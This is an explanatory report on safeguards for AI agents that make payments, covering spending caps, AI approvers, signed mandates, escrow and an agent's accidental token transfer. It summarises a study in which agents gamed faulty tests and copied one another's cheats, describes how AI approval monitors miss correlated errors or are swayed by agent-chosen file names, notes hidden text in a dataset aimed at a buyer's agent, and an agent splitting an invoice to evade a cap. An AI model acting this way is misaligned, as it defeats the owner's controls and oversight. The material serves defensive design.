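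Suppose a magazine wants an agent to pay its freelance writers every Friday until December. The magazine signs the standing delegation once. Each Friday the service issues a permission, lasting perhaps an hour, for that week's payments. If the editor changes the rules on Wednesday, the new rules apply on Friday without anyone reauthorising the agent. The service also checks each payment against the permission, the magazine's rules and a description of what the payment system will do. A refusal on any of these grounds is final, and a person's approval can't extend the agent's authority beyond the original grant.

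Short-lived permissions protect better against a stolen credential than against a compromised agent. If a thief copies Friday's permission, it will be useless by Saturday. But if someone hijacks the agent on Tuesday and nobody notices, the service will still issue the agent a new permission on Friday, and the hijacker could then make any payment that passes the checks.

AgentBound remains a proposal. Kaul and colleagues specified a benchmark but reported no results, and they promised to release the code later. The framework is not designed to defend against prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The whole design depends on the central service and its signing keys staying secure.

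### When both approvers are AI

A principal might try to reproduce a bank's joint control by having a second AI agent approve the first one's payments. But *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that people can't approve their own requests, while agents may be able to by routing the requests through one another. The agent that requests a payment should therefore be unable to choose or instruct the agent that approves it.

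Suppose two approvers each miss 5 per cent of bad payments. If their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent of bad payments (0.05 × 0.05) will get past both. If the second approver misses half of the bad payments that the first one misses, 2.5 per cent will get past both, which is ten times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

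share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation figures come from simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of 15 openly available models as they judged the same true-or-false claims. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those figures to the two payment approvers.

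| Correlation between errors | Share of the first approver's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both, per 10,000 bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% | 25 |
| 0.26 | 30% | about 150 |
| 0.36 | 39% | about 200 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 250 |

These are only illustrations, because judging general claims is different from approving payments. They still suggest that choosing a second model from another family helps, but that the two models are far from independent.

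Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about mixing families. In their data, mixing lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the other. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, because the individual error rates were high enough for many errors to coincide by chance. These results may therefore understate the value of mixing families when approvers are more accurate. At an error rate of 5 per cent, chance accounts for only 25 of the roughly 200 shared misses in the table's third row, and the rest come from correlation. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, so the correlation may rise as approvers improve.

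Giving the approvers different information may protect better than changing the model, because if both read the same forged invoice, both may believe it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) notes that accountants check a payment against records the requester does not control. They compare the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and they independently verify any change of bank details. The paper finds that published designs for AI monitors rarely follow this principle.

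### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents' errors can also become correlated during use, when the agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test. The agent could submit a correct program and fail, report the fault, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

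In Vaid's experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

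Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

These results are a reason not to multiply error rates measured on each agent separately, because the same model, under the same rule, behaved very differently once it could see what others had done. But Vaid did not test two approvers judging the same payment, and every task was a programming problem, so the study gives no figure for how often both would miss a bad one. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

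The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked and still caught nearly everything, which is encouraging for joint control. It had a clear rule and could read the code itself. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. This suggests that each review should start fresh. A second approver should see the payment and the supporting records, but not the first approver's verdict or a history of what others have approved.

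### The costs of a second check

Technical checks add little delay to occasional actions. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a signature took about a third of a second on the real chip with only the fixed checks, and about 1.4 seconds when an AI judge also reviewed it. The judge could handle fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting, so it would not suit a stream of tiny payments. A person may take hours to respond, which is a serious problem if an insurance premium is due that evening.

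A credential service also creates a new point of failure. It puts many keys in one place, where a single break-in can expose them all. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which in June 2024 detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their credentials. A credential service can also fail without an attack. In Kenney and colleagues' own test, one connection didn't work because the service sent the key in the wrong form. Nothing leaked, but an agent that relied on that connection could not have done its job.

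Principals have to decide in advance what happens when a check is unavailable. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, blocks new payments if a required control stops working. That is sensible for most payments, but the principal then needs another way to make urgent ones.

Constant approval requests take up the user's attention and can lead to careless approval. Bucci and colleagues write that the user can also get so tired of interruptions that she grants the agent broad permissions to make them stop. They propose asking only about risky actions or ones chosen in advance.

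### A person, a fixed rule or another model

A fixed rule should make the decision wherever the principal can state the right answer beforehand. It is fast and consistent, and persuasion can't change its result. But it will approve any payment that meets its terms, even a wrong one. A rule that allows payments to listed suppliers will approve a second payment for the same work unless it checks for duplicates. If a fraudster gets a false account onto the list, the rule will approve every payment to it.

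A different model can consider cases nobody anticipated, but its judgment is less dependable. Sambrook and Sovio's judge was a different model from the agents it supervised. When the owner had named the document to be signed, the judge blocked all 60 attempts to substitute one with an unrelated name. It blocked none of the 60 attempts when the substitute's name sounded plausible. The judge saw only a summary of the request, including a file name the agent had chosen, so the attacker could influence the evidence.

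A person can notice that a request makes no sense and telephone the supplier. Sambrook and Sovio's system asks for human approval when the owner can't specify the document in advance, but their experiments don't show how well people review these requests. In the attack trials, nobody reviewed the requests, and the system treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. In a harmless trial, the test software approved the request automatically.

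In *AI-GRACE*, the client reviews a payment in the bank's own interface, not in a message written by the agent. The approval covers a particular payee, account, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. This prevents a hijacked agent from showing the client one payment and making another.

A small business paying its suppliers could reasonably let a fixed rule approve payments that match a purchase order and a verified bank account, while the owner personally approves new suppliers and changed bank details. A second model could check both kinds of payment and stop them or refer them to the owner, but not approve them. If that model tends to miss the same problems as the first agent, it will catch fewer bad payments than the owner hoped, but it still can't approve any that the rule or the owner would have refused.

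## Limiting amount, recipient, purpose and time

A small business that uses a fixed rule to approve its agent's payments has to decide how much the rule lets the agent pay, to whom, for what and until when. If the bank or wallet enforces these limits, it will refuse any payment outside them, whatever the agent's reasons.

### Seven conditions for a standing payment

Each of the seven conditions in the SEC staff's 2017 letter on standing payment instructions suggests a setting for an agent that makes repeated payments.

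1. A named payee. The client signs an instruction to the custodian that gives the payee's name and either an address or an account number. An agent's principal should save the account number at the bank, because a fraudster can open an account in a name close to a supplier's.
2. Written authority. The client authorises the adviser in writing to direct transfers, either on a schedule or "from time to time". For an agent, the authority belongs in the settings of the bank or wallet and not only in the agent's instructions. If the dates are known, a schedule lets the bank refuse a payment on the wrong day.
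3. Verification and prompt notice. The custodian checks that the instruction came from the client and notifies the client after each transfer. The bank should confirm an agent's new permission on a device the agent can't use, and send payment alerts there too. If the agent pays thirty times an hour, a running total will be more useful than thirty alerts.
4. Power to end it. The client can change or cancel the instruction. A principal should be able to cancel at the bank without help from the agent or its operator.
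5. No power to change the payee. The adviser can't alter the payee's identity, address or other details. An agent that pays suppliers should not be able to edit the supplier list, and a full login to the accounting software may let it do both.
6. An unrelated payee. The adviser keeps records showing that the payee is not a related party and does not share the adviser's address. An agent has no business partners, but its operator may. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, for example, so a user might want to know which shops pay Meta before letting Muse choose among them.
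7. Initial and yearly confirmation. The custodian confirms the instruction in writing at the start and again every year. A year is too long for an agent whose model and task may both change within months. An expiry date is also safer than a reminder, because the permission ends if the principal does nothing.

These conditions closely restrict who can be paid, but none of them caps the amount. That is reasonable if the main worry is an adviser who steals, since she gains nothing by overpaying a client's builder. But an agent can do plenty of harm without stealing, for example by paying an honest builder's bill repeatedly.

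The conditions also don't limit what a payment is for, except by limiting who can be paid. A payment to a landlord is almost certainly for rent, but a supermarket may sell gift cards. A thief who hijacked a shopping agent could have it buy gift cards at an approved supermarket and email him the codes, and the bank would see an ordinary payment.

### Calculating exposure

Some cards and wallets cap each payment but not the day's total. Exposure is then the smaller of two amounts:

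exposure = min(reachable balance, cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until stopped).

Suppose an agent can reach $50,000 and make 30 payments an hour of up to $200 each, for a total of $6,000 an hour. If nobody stops it for 24 hours, these limits allow $144,000 in payments, so the whole $50,000 is exposed. The agent could empty the account overnight, in eight hours and twenty minutes. The $200 cap therefore gives the account little protection.

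A cap on total spending works much better. A rolling cap of $1,000 limits what the agent can spend in any 24-hour period, so its exposure over 24 hours is $1,000. A calendar-day cap resets at midnight, so the agent could spend $1,000 at 11.50 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12.10 a.m., which raises its 24-hour exposure to $2,000. If it takes three full days to stop the agent, the rolling cap allows $3,000 and the calendar-day cap up to $4,000.

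The principal can also limit how much money the agent can reach. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood gives trading agents a dedicated account, which the customer funds separately. An agent with a $2,000 account can lose at most $2,000, even if every other limit fails, provided the account has no overdraft, borrowing or automatic top-up. But somebody has to refill the account, and a bill may go unpaid if they forget.

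### When permitted payments do harm together

A series of payments can be harmful even if each one is within the limits. An agent might book three hotels for the same night because the first two were slow to confirm. It might pay an invoice on Tuesday and again on Friday when the supplier sends a reminder. The order of actions can also cause harm. If an agent cancels a home insurance policy on Monday and buys a cheaper one on Thursday, both actions are permitted, but the house is uninsured for three days.

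Checking a sequence of payments requires a record of what the agent has already done. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets for agents in August 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the wallets' spending controls limit single payments but not sequences. Developers who build agents on these wallets have to add any rules about sequences themselves.

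Some of these rules are simple. The payment system can block a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number, or a second booking for the same night. It can also block the cancellation of a policy until the new insurer has confirmed cover. A principal can write such rules only for harmful sequences they have thought of, so they still need a cap on the total. The record should also be outside the agent's control, since an agent that loses track of its earlier payments can't reliably check for duplicates.

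### Two requests at once

A cap on total spending can fail if the agent makes two requests at the same moment. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent has spent $600 when it asks to pay two suppliers $300 each. The program that checks the first request adds $300 to the $600 and approves the payment because $900 is within the cap. If it checks the second request before recording the first, it still reads the total as $600 and approves that payment too, which brings the total to $1,200.

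More requests make the problem worse. Ten simultaneous requests for $300 each could all pass, bringing the total to $3,600. The danger is greatest when a company runs many copies of an agent on one budget, because the copies may well try to pay at the same time.

The remedy is to reserve money before approving a payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that does this. They are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and their paper presents a design without test results. The reservation is "atomic", meaning the system checks the remaining budget and sets money aside in one indivisible step. The table shows the difference.

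| Step | Separate check and record | Reservation first |
|---|---|---|
| First $300 request | Reads $600 spent and approves | Reads $600 spent and reserves $300 |
| Second $300 request | Still reads $600 spent and approves | Finds $900 spent or reserved and refuses |
| Final total | $1,200 | $900 |

In ChainIT's protocol, the system first writes the proposed payment in a standard form and computes a digital fingerprint of it. Any change to the payee, account or amount produces a different fingerprint. The system checks that the agent's authority is still valid and covers the payment, then reserves the money. If the payment needs a person's approval, the system requests it and checks everything again. Once these steps succeed, it issues a credential that works once and only for that payment.

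A separate program at the point of payment recomputes the fingerprint from the instruction it is about to send. If the fingerprints match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment. An agent therefore can't reserve $300 for a known supplier and then send $900 to someone else.

If the connection is lost, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. Blackburn and colleagues require the program to check before trying again, since it could otherwise pay the supplier twice. The reservation should presumably stay in place until then, or another payment could use money that has already been spent.

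A hijacked agent could also reserve the day's budget by proposing payments it never completes, so unused reservations need to expire quickly. The protocol can only count payments that pass through it, so if the agent also has a company card that ChainIT's system doesn't control, the $1,000 cap doesn't limit spending on that card.

### Signed mandates in AP2

A shop or bank that receives a payment request from an agent also needs to know what limits the user set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts those limits in a signed digital document called a mandate. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The donation was announced on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the donation is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

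The published specification is version 0.2. Some older descriptions, such as *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, refer to an "Intent Mandate" and a "Cart Mandate". Version 0.2 instead has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

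Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves closed mandates for one exact purchase. A user who wants the agent to buy something later approves open mandates, which contain limits. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies must then check that the purchase fits the limits, using ordinary program code, not a language model.

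AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes two sample open mandates for buying a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. They specify the product, size and quantity, allow one shop and a price of up to $200, and expire after an hour. The agent closes them with a purchase at $199. The mandates limit amount, recipient, purpose and time very tightly, but only because the user knew exactly what to buy.

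An allowance, such as the grocery allowance of $150 a week for sixteen weeks, is harder to express. AP2 can allow one payment a week, but then a second grocery purchase in the same week would fail. It can also allow payments on demand up to a total budget, here $2,400. That budget doesn't reset each week, so the agent could spend all of it in the first few days. One solution is to sign sixteen payment mandates, each with a $150 budget and a one-week window. Developers can also define new kinds of limit.

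AP2's documentation also seems inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, and the trainers mandate sets it at 20000, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would enforce a limit a hundred times too high. Anyone who sets up a mandate should check that a payment just over the limit fails.

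### What a mandate proves

A valid signature on a mandate shows that someone with the right key approved its exact terms and that nobody has changed them since. The key does not always belong to the user. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the company that provides the agent shows the user the terms, gets her approval and signs with its own key. The shop then has to trust that company. If the user later denies having agreed, this signature is weaker evidence than one made with a credential she controls.

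AP2 also guards against replay, which means presenting a genuine authorisation again or using it for a different purchase. Each closed mandate contains a fingerprint of one checkout, so it won't work for another. Each open mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without also stealing the key.

The agent itself is harder to stop. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might use one open mandate for several purchases. The specification forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt, presumably with an exception for mandates that allow repeat payments. But payment companies only "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, so that check is optional.

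AP2's designers suggest that ordinary code could check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That helps if the language model can't bypass the code. A principal should still ask whether the payment company itself enforces single use and budgets. Under AP2's budget rule, the payment company compares the new total with the maximum, approves the payment, and then adds it to the total. Unless the company checks and updates the total in one step, two simultaneous requests could exceed the budget.

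A mandate can't show that the agent chose well. Suppose a user signs a mandate that lists four printers and allows up to $300. The agent buys the most expensive one, although the cheapest was in stock and would have met the user's needs. Every signature is valid and the purchase is within the limits. The agent also drafts the mandate before the user sees it, so the list itself may include an unsuitable printer.

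Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that disputes over agents' payments raise three questions: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Mandates are useful evidence on all three, but they don't help a user who agrees that the purchase was within bounds and still thinks it was foolish.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

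In February 2026 an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency when it meant to send a small tip. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent as an experiment and given it a wallet with about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash told the agent to make no mistakes, but otherwise paid more attention to its desires and autonomy than to guardrails.

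Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began tipping people who asked for help on the social network X. On 22 February a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send him roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent more than 52 million tokens instead.

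The agent estimated the loss at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because too few buyers were available for so many tokens at once.

Sources give two explanations of the cause. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* describes a thousandfold error, in which the agent sent about 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. In Pash's account, as reported by SolanaFloor, the agent's software crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long, before saving the agent's recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its personality and long-term notes, but no memory of already holding about 52 million tokens. It bought a small amount for the tip, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase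 and sent all of it.

Pash's explanation is more convincing because he built the system and his account explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that exact amount only by coincidence. The blockchain company Edge & Node notes that the published post-mortem also ruled out a deliberate prompt injection. Pash is not a neutral witness, and some people suspected a publicity stunt, but HODL FM found no public confirmation of that.

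The table shows what difference various limits would have made if the wallet, and not the agent, had enforced them.

| Limit | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| $500 per transfer, for every token | Blocks it and still allows a $300 tip |
| $1,000 in any 24 hours, for every token | Blocks it |
| The same two caps, for SOL only | None, because the agent sent LOBSTAR |
| 30 transfers an hour | None, because there was only one transfer |
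| Approved recipients only | Blocks it, but also ends tips to strangers |
| Tips only | None, because the agent meant it as a tip |
| Permission that expires after a week | None, because it happened within three days of launch |
| A separate wallet with one day's tips | Reduces the loss to that day's tips |
| A person's approval above $500 | Blocks it, unless the person approves without looking |
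| Prompt notice to the owner | Very little, because nobody could reverse the transfer |

A cap on each transfer would have been the simplest solution. The tokens' value was uncertain, but even the $40,000 that the recipient received was eighty times a $500 limit. However, a list of limits for known assets would have missed LOBSTAR, because that token didn't exist when Pash set up the wallet. The safer default is for the wallet to refuse to transfer any asset until the owner sets a limit for it.

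### When limits are too tight

Strict limits can also cause losses. Suppose an agent pays the household bills with a $200 cap, and the electricity bill for a cold January is $212. The wallet blocks the payment. If nobody notices, the household may owe a late fee, even though the bill was correct and the payment was going to the right payee.

The agent may also get around the limit, for example by splitting a $380 invoice into two payments of $190, perhaps only to finish its task. The supplier gets the right amount, but the limit no longer brings large invoices to the owner's attention.

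People also find ways around limits. A user who has dealt with five refusals in a week may raise the cap to $5,000 and forget about it. Blackburn and colleagues propose letting the agent act alone within a set range and requiring a person's approval for anything outside it, such as a new payee or a larger amount. They don't report how often limits stop useful work, so a principal has to find the right range from experience.

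Past payments are a good guide for setting the cap. Say a business made 60 supplier payments last month, of which three were above $200 and 20 were above $100. With a $200 cap, the owner would have had three payments to approve. A $100 cap would have meant 20 approvals and a greater risk of careless ones.

A principal can often raise the cap on each payment without increasing the maximum loss. If the agent has a rolling cap of $1,000 in 24 hours, raising its payment cap from $200 to $400 leaves the maximum loss over that period at $1,000. A single mistake could now cost $400, but the agent could pay the electricity bill. Raising the rolling cap is a bigger step because it increases the maximum loss.

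A rolling cap can also block an essential payment. If a faulty or hijacked agent spends the whole $1,000 on office chairs in the morning, it can't pay an insurance premium that afternoon. It is therefore better to pay essential bills from a separate budget or by standing order.

When a payment exceeds a limit, the system should ask the principal about that payment instead of just refusing it. In AP2, the shop or the payment provider can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. In ChainIT's protocol, a person's approval likewise covers one transaction and leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged. The principal can pay the $212 bill today and decide whether the cap is too low after reviewing a few months of refusals. If only the electricity bill keeps exceeding the cap, the principal can raise it for the electricity company only.

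## Using escrow when payment depends on a result

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose on a purchase, but it doesn't make the seller deliver. If an agent pays $2,000 for a dataset and receives an empty file, the payment may have passed every check on amount, recipient and purpose. Escrow reduces this risk by having a third party hold the buyer's money until the seller has met a stated condition.

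### How ordinary escrow works

House sales in California depend on escrow, so the state has detailed rules about it. The California Department of Real Estate's handbook chapter *Escrow* calls it "a small and short-lived trust arrangement". The buyer deposits money with an escrow holder, and the seller deposits a signed deed. Both sign written instructions that list the conditions of the sale, such as an inspection report. When they have met all the conditions, the escrow holder pays the seller and delivers the deed. If the deadline passes first, the holder can't accept late performance unless both sides extend it. They can also agree to cancel and take back their deposits.

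Once both sides have signed joint instructions, neither can change them alone. The escrow holder acts for both sides, must stay strictly neutral, and has no discretion or role in settling disputes. If the buyer and seller both claim the money, the holder can ask a court to decide through a procedure called interpleader. The court keeps the money while the two sides argue their claims.

Courts require an escrow holder to comply strictly with the parties' instructions, but it has no general duty to police their affairs. In *Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.*, a title company held money to pay off a $425,000 loan, with instructions to pay the original lender, Talbert. It paid Talbert even though it knew that Talbert had transferred the loan to a firm called Summit, which never received the money. Justice Brown (2002) wrote for the California Supreme Court that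 the company owed Summit nothing because Summit was not a party to the escrow. An agent that puts the wrong payee in its instructions therefore can't count on the holder to correct the mistake.

### When the agent decides on release

An agent that pays into an independent escrow gives up control of the money. Someone who hijacks the agent the next day can't redirect the $2,000, provided the agent has no authority to approve changes to the instructions or accept the goods.

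An agent that decides whether to release the payment has much more power. The buyer should get the money back if the seller fails to deliver, but the seller is entitled to it after delivering properly. The agent could harm the buyer by paying for a worthless file, or harm the seller by refunding the buyer after a good one arrives. If the agent also holds the file, it has custody of both parties' assets, although the seller may have had no say in choosing the agent.

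A lawyer named O'Connell was in a similar position when he represented the buyers of 1.4 million shares and agreed to hold the seller's share certificates. On 30 April 2001, before the sale had met its closing conditions, the seller withdrew and demanded the certificates back. O'Connell closed the sale anyway. He later argued that he had expected the seller to sue, so closing was equivalent to interpleader, in which the holder of disputed property asks a court to decide who gets it. In *Virtanen v. O'Connell* (Moore, 2006), a California appeals court rejected that argument and upheld a $1,985,000 judgment against O'Connell and his firm. His duty to his own clients did not excuse him, because he could have kept the certificates or gone to court.

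A buyer's agent has the same conflict of interest and may be easier to manipulate. The seller supplies the file the agent has to judge, and could hide text in it telling the agent to report that the data passed inspection.

The operator could also need a licence. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *MTA Opinion Letter Redacted* (2023) concerns a platform that held money for freelancers and released it after notice of an agreed event. The platform argued that it acted for the people receiving the money and was not a neutral third party. The regulator replied that this was still escrow and that the money belonged in an escrow trust account. It might treat an operator whose agent holds and releases buyers' money the same way.

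### Buying a $2,000 dataset

Suppose a letting company wants its agent to buy 50,000 rental listings for $2,000 from a seller it has never used. The purchase could go as follows.

1. Instructions. The company and the seller agree on the price, deadline, contents of the file, inspection period and arbitrator. They also record the finished file's checksum, a digital fingerprint of its contents.
2. Deposit. The agent pays $2,000 to an independent escrow holder, which confirms to the seller that it has the money.
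3. Delivery. The seller uploads the file to storage that the escrow holder controls.
4. Automatic check. An ordinary program compares the checksum, counts the rows and looks for the required columns. If the upload is damaged, the seller can send it again before the deadline.
5. Inspection. The company has five working days to compare a random sample with the original advertisements.
6. Release or dispute. If the company accepts the data, the holder pays the seller. If it objects, the holder keeps the money until both sides agree or the arbitrator decides.

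The sample doesn't have to be large. If 5 per cent of the listings are invented, a random sample of 60 rows has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The company should draw the sample after delivery, so the seller can't prepare those rows specially. The instructions also need to state how many bad rows justify a refund.

The escrow terms must also cover what happens if the buyer doesn't respond. If the escrow holder then releases the payment, a company whose agent has crashed will pay even for bad data. If the holder refunds it, the company could copy good data, do nothing and get its money back. Unlike a house, data can't be reliably returned, because the buyer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. One solution is for the company to inspect the data in the holder's storage and download it only when the seller is paid.

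| Condition | Who can check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file arrived on time | A program | It may be empty |
| The checksum matches | A program | The promised file may itself be poor |
| It has 50,000 rows and the right columns | A program | Some rows may be invented |
| Sampled rents match the advertisements | A program or a person | The advertisements may be out of date |
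| The data is fit for setting rents | A person with relevant knowledge | Experts may disagree |

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a particularly strict form of automatic checking. The agent attaches a mathematical proof to each action, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before allowing the action. When the agent proves it has reached the contract's goal, the escrow pays out without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds the money. The design is meant to work even if someone has hijacked the agent. It suits goals the parties can define exactly, but they would have to turn "fit for setting rents" into a formal statement before an agent could prove it.

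### Letters of credit

International traders can also avoid having the payer judge the goods by using a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. A coffee importer might arrange one that requires a shipping document and an inspector's certificate. The bank takes on its own obligation to pay rather than just holding a deposit.

Under the International Chamber of Commerce's *UCP 600* rules, banks deal with "documents and not with goods, services or performance", so a buyer can't block payment over a dispute with the seller. In New York, *Section 5-108 Issuer's rights and obligations* (New York State Senate) generally requires a bank to pay if the documents appear on their face to comply strictly with the letter of credit's terms, and gives it at most seven business days to decide.

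The bank's clerk doesn't need to know anything about coffee, because the inspector has already judged it. The letting company and its seller could also name an independent data auditor and make payment depend on the auditor's signed certificate. A person assesses the data, and a program can verify the signature. But if the auditor is careless or takes a bribe from the seller, the company will pay for bad data even though the certificate is valid. And if the buyer's own agent can issue the certificate, that agent again controls the release of payment.

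### Escrow contracts on blockchains

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and move assets, can act as the escrow holder. It can carry out a decision, but somebody or something still has to decide whether the work was good enough. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system all at once, but the comparison with a court is too strong for this reason.

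*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between agents. The buyer deposits the money, and the seller submits a reference to the finished work, such as a fingerprint of the file. A single "evaluator", which can be a third party, another program or the buyer, then approves or rejects the work. If the evaluator doesn't decide before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

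The draft standard provides no arbitration, and a rejection or expiry is final. Crapis and colleagues argue that the seller is protected because the buyer can't withdraw the money once the job is funded. But this protects the seller only if the evaluator is independent. If the letting company's agent is also the evaluator, it can take the dataset, reject it and recover the $2,000.

At least one escrow of this kind is in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of agents on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On one of the blockchains, Base, 669 reviews came with a record of payment, and for 668 of them the money had gone into the shared escrow of the Agent Commerce Protocol. These figures cover only reviewed jobs and don't show how often buyers and sellers disagreed. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*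 reports that World Chain announced its adoption of the draft standard in March 2026, but the announcement doesn't show that the standard is regularly used there.

| Design | Status | What triggers payment | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Commerce Protocol | In use on Base | Successful completion, which an evaluator may check | A job that fails or expires leads to a refund |
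| *ERC-8183* | Draft standard | The evaluator's approval | The evaluator's decision is final |
| *TessPay* (2026) | Research proposal | Cryptographic proof that the agent did the task | A protected record of the job provides evidence |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) | Research proposal | No challenge within a set period | A panel of human experts or AI agents decides |

In the last design, the seller puts up a deposit before starting work, and a buyer who wants to challenge the result must match it. This discourages frivolous complaints, but it could also deter a small buyer with a valid one, especially if the deposit is large compared with the price.

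Adding an evaluator creates another party to corrupt. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly control it, or create many false evaluators, hoping a buyer picks one. Crapis and colleagues suggest using reputation scores or financial stakes for valuable jobs. But Xiong and colleagues found that faking or ruining an agent's reputation on Base cost a median of $0.0027, and they flagged 90.6 per cent of reviewers there as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. A buyer would do better to choose an evaluator it knows from outside the system.

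### When the contract or its data is wrong

A smart contract runs its code even if the code doesn't match what the parties agreed. The text of ERC-8183 requires a buyer to state the expected price when depositing the money, so that the seller can't raise it at the last moment. The sample code published with the text leaves this check out. If a developer copied that code, a seller could raise the price from $2,000 to $5,000 just before the deposit, and the contract would take the higher amount if the buyer had authorised it to draw that much. The parties would also still have to trust the administrator, because the sample code lets an administrator replace the contract's code, or raise fees until they consume the whole payment, even after the buyer has deposited the money.

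Contracts can also act on false information. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists faulty code, key management and the integrity of oracles, which supply outside facts to a blockchain, among the remaining trust problems. If a storage service wrongly reports that the dataset has arrived, a contract that relies on that report will pay the seller anyway. The buyer may then have to ask the seller for a refund or go to court.

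A delay between the report and the payment gives the buyer time to object, provided the contract can freeze the money after an objection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that parties to high-value deals agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods, but acknowledges that such remedies work only at human speed. A few days' delay is reasonable for a $2,000 dataset but not for a payment of a fraction of a cent. For very small purchases, the agent can buy a few items at a time and stop if they are bad.

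### A reserve for regular bills

In US mortgages, "escrow" refers to a different arrangement, in which the company that collects the loan payments also collects money each month for property taxes and insurance and pays those bills when they fall due. Payment doesn't depend on a result, but a principal whose agent pays bills from a limited account has a similar problem. The principal has to keep enough money in the account for the next bill without leaving too much within the agent's reach.

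Under the federal rule in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1024.17 Escrow accounts* (12 CFR 1024.17), a mortgage servicer may collect each month one-twelfth of the bills it expects to pay that year. It may also keep a cushion of up to one-sixth of that total. It must analyse the account every year and, if the borrower is up to date with payments, refund any surplus of $50 or more within 30 days. It may refund a smaller surplus or credit it towards the next year.

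By analogy, an agent that pays $12,000 of bills a year would receive $1,000 a month and keep a cushion of no more than $2,000. That cap applies to the lowest month-end balance, so if the bills come as two payments of $6,000, in June and December, the account could hold $8,000 just before each. The principal's exposure would then be four times the cushion. Paying the large bills by standing order would reduce that exposure.

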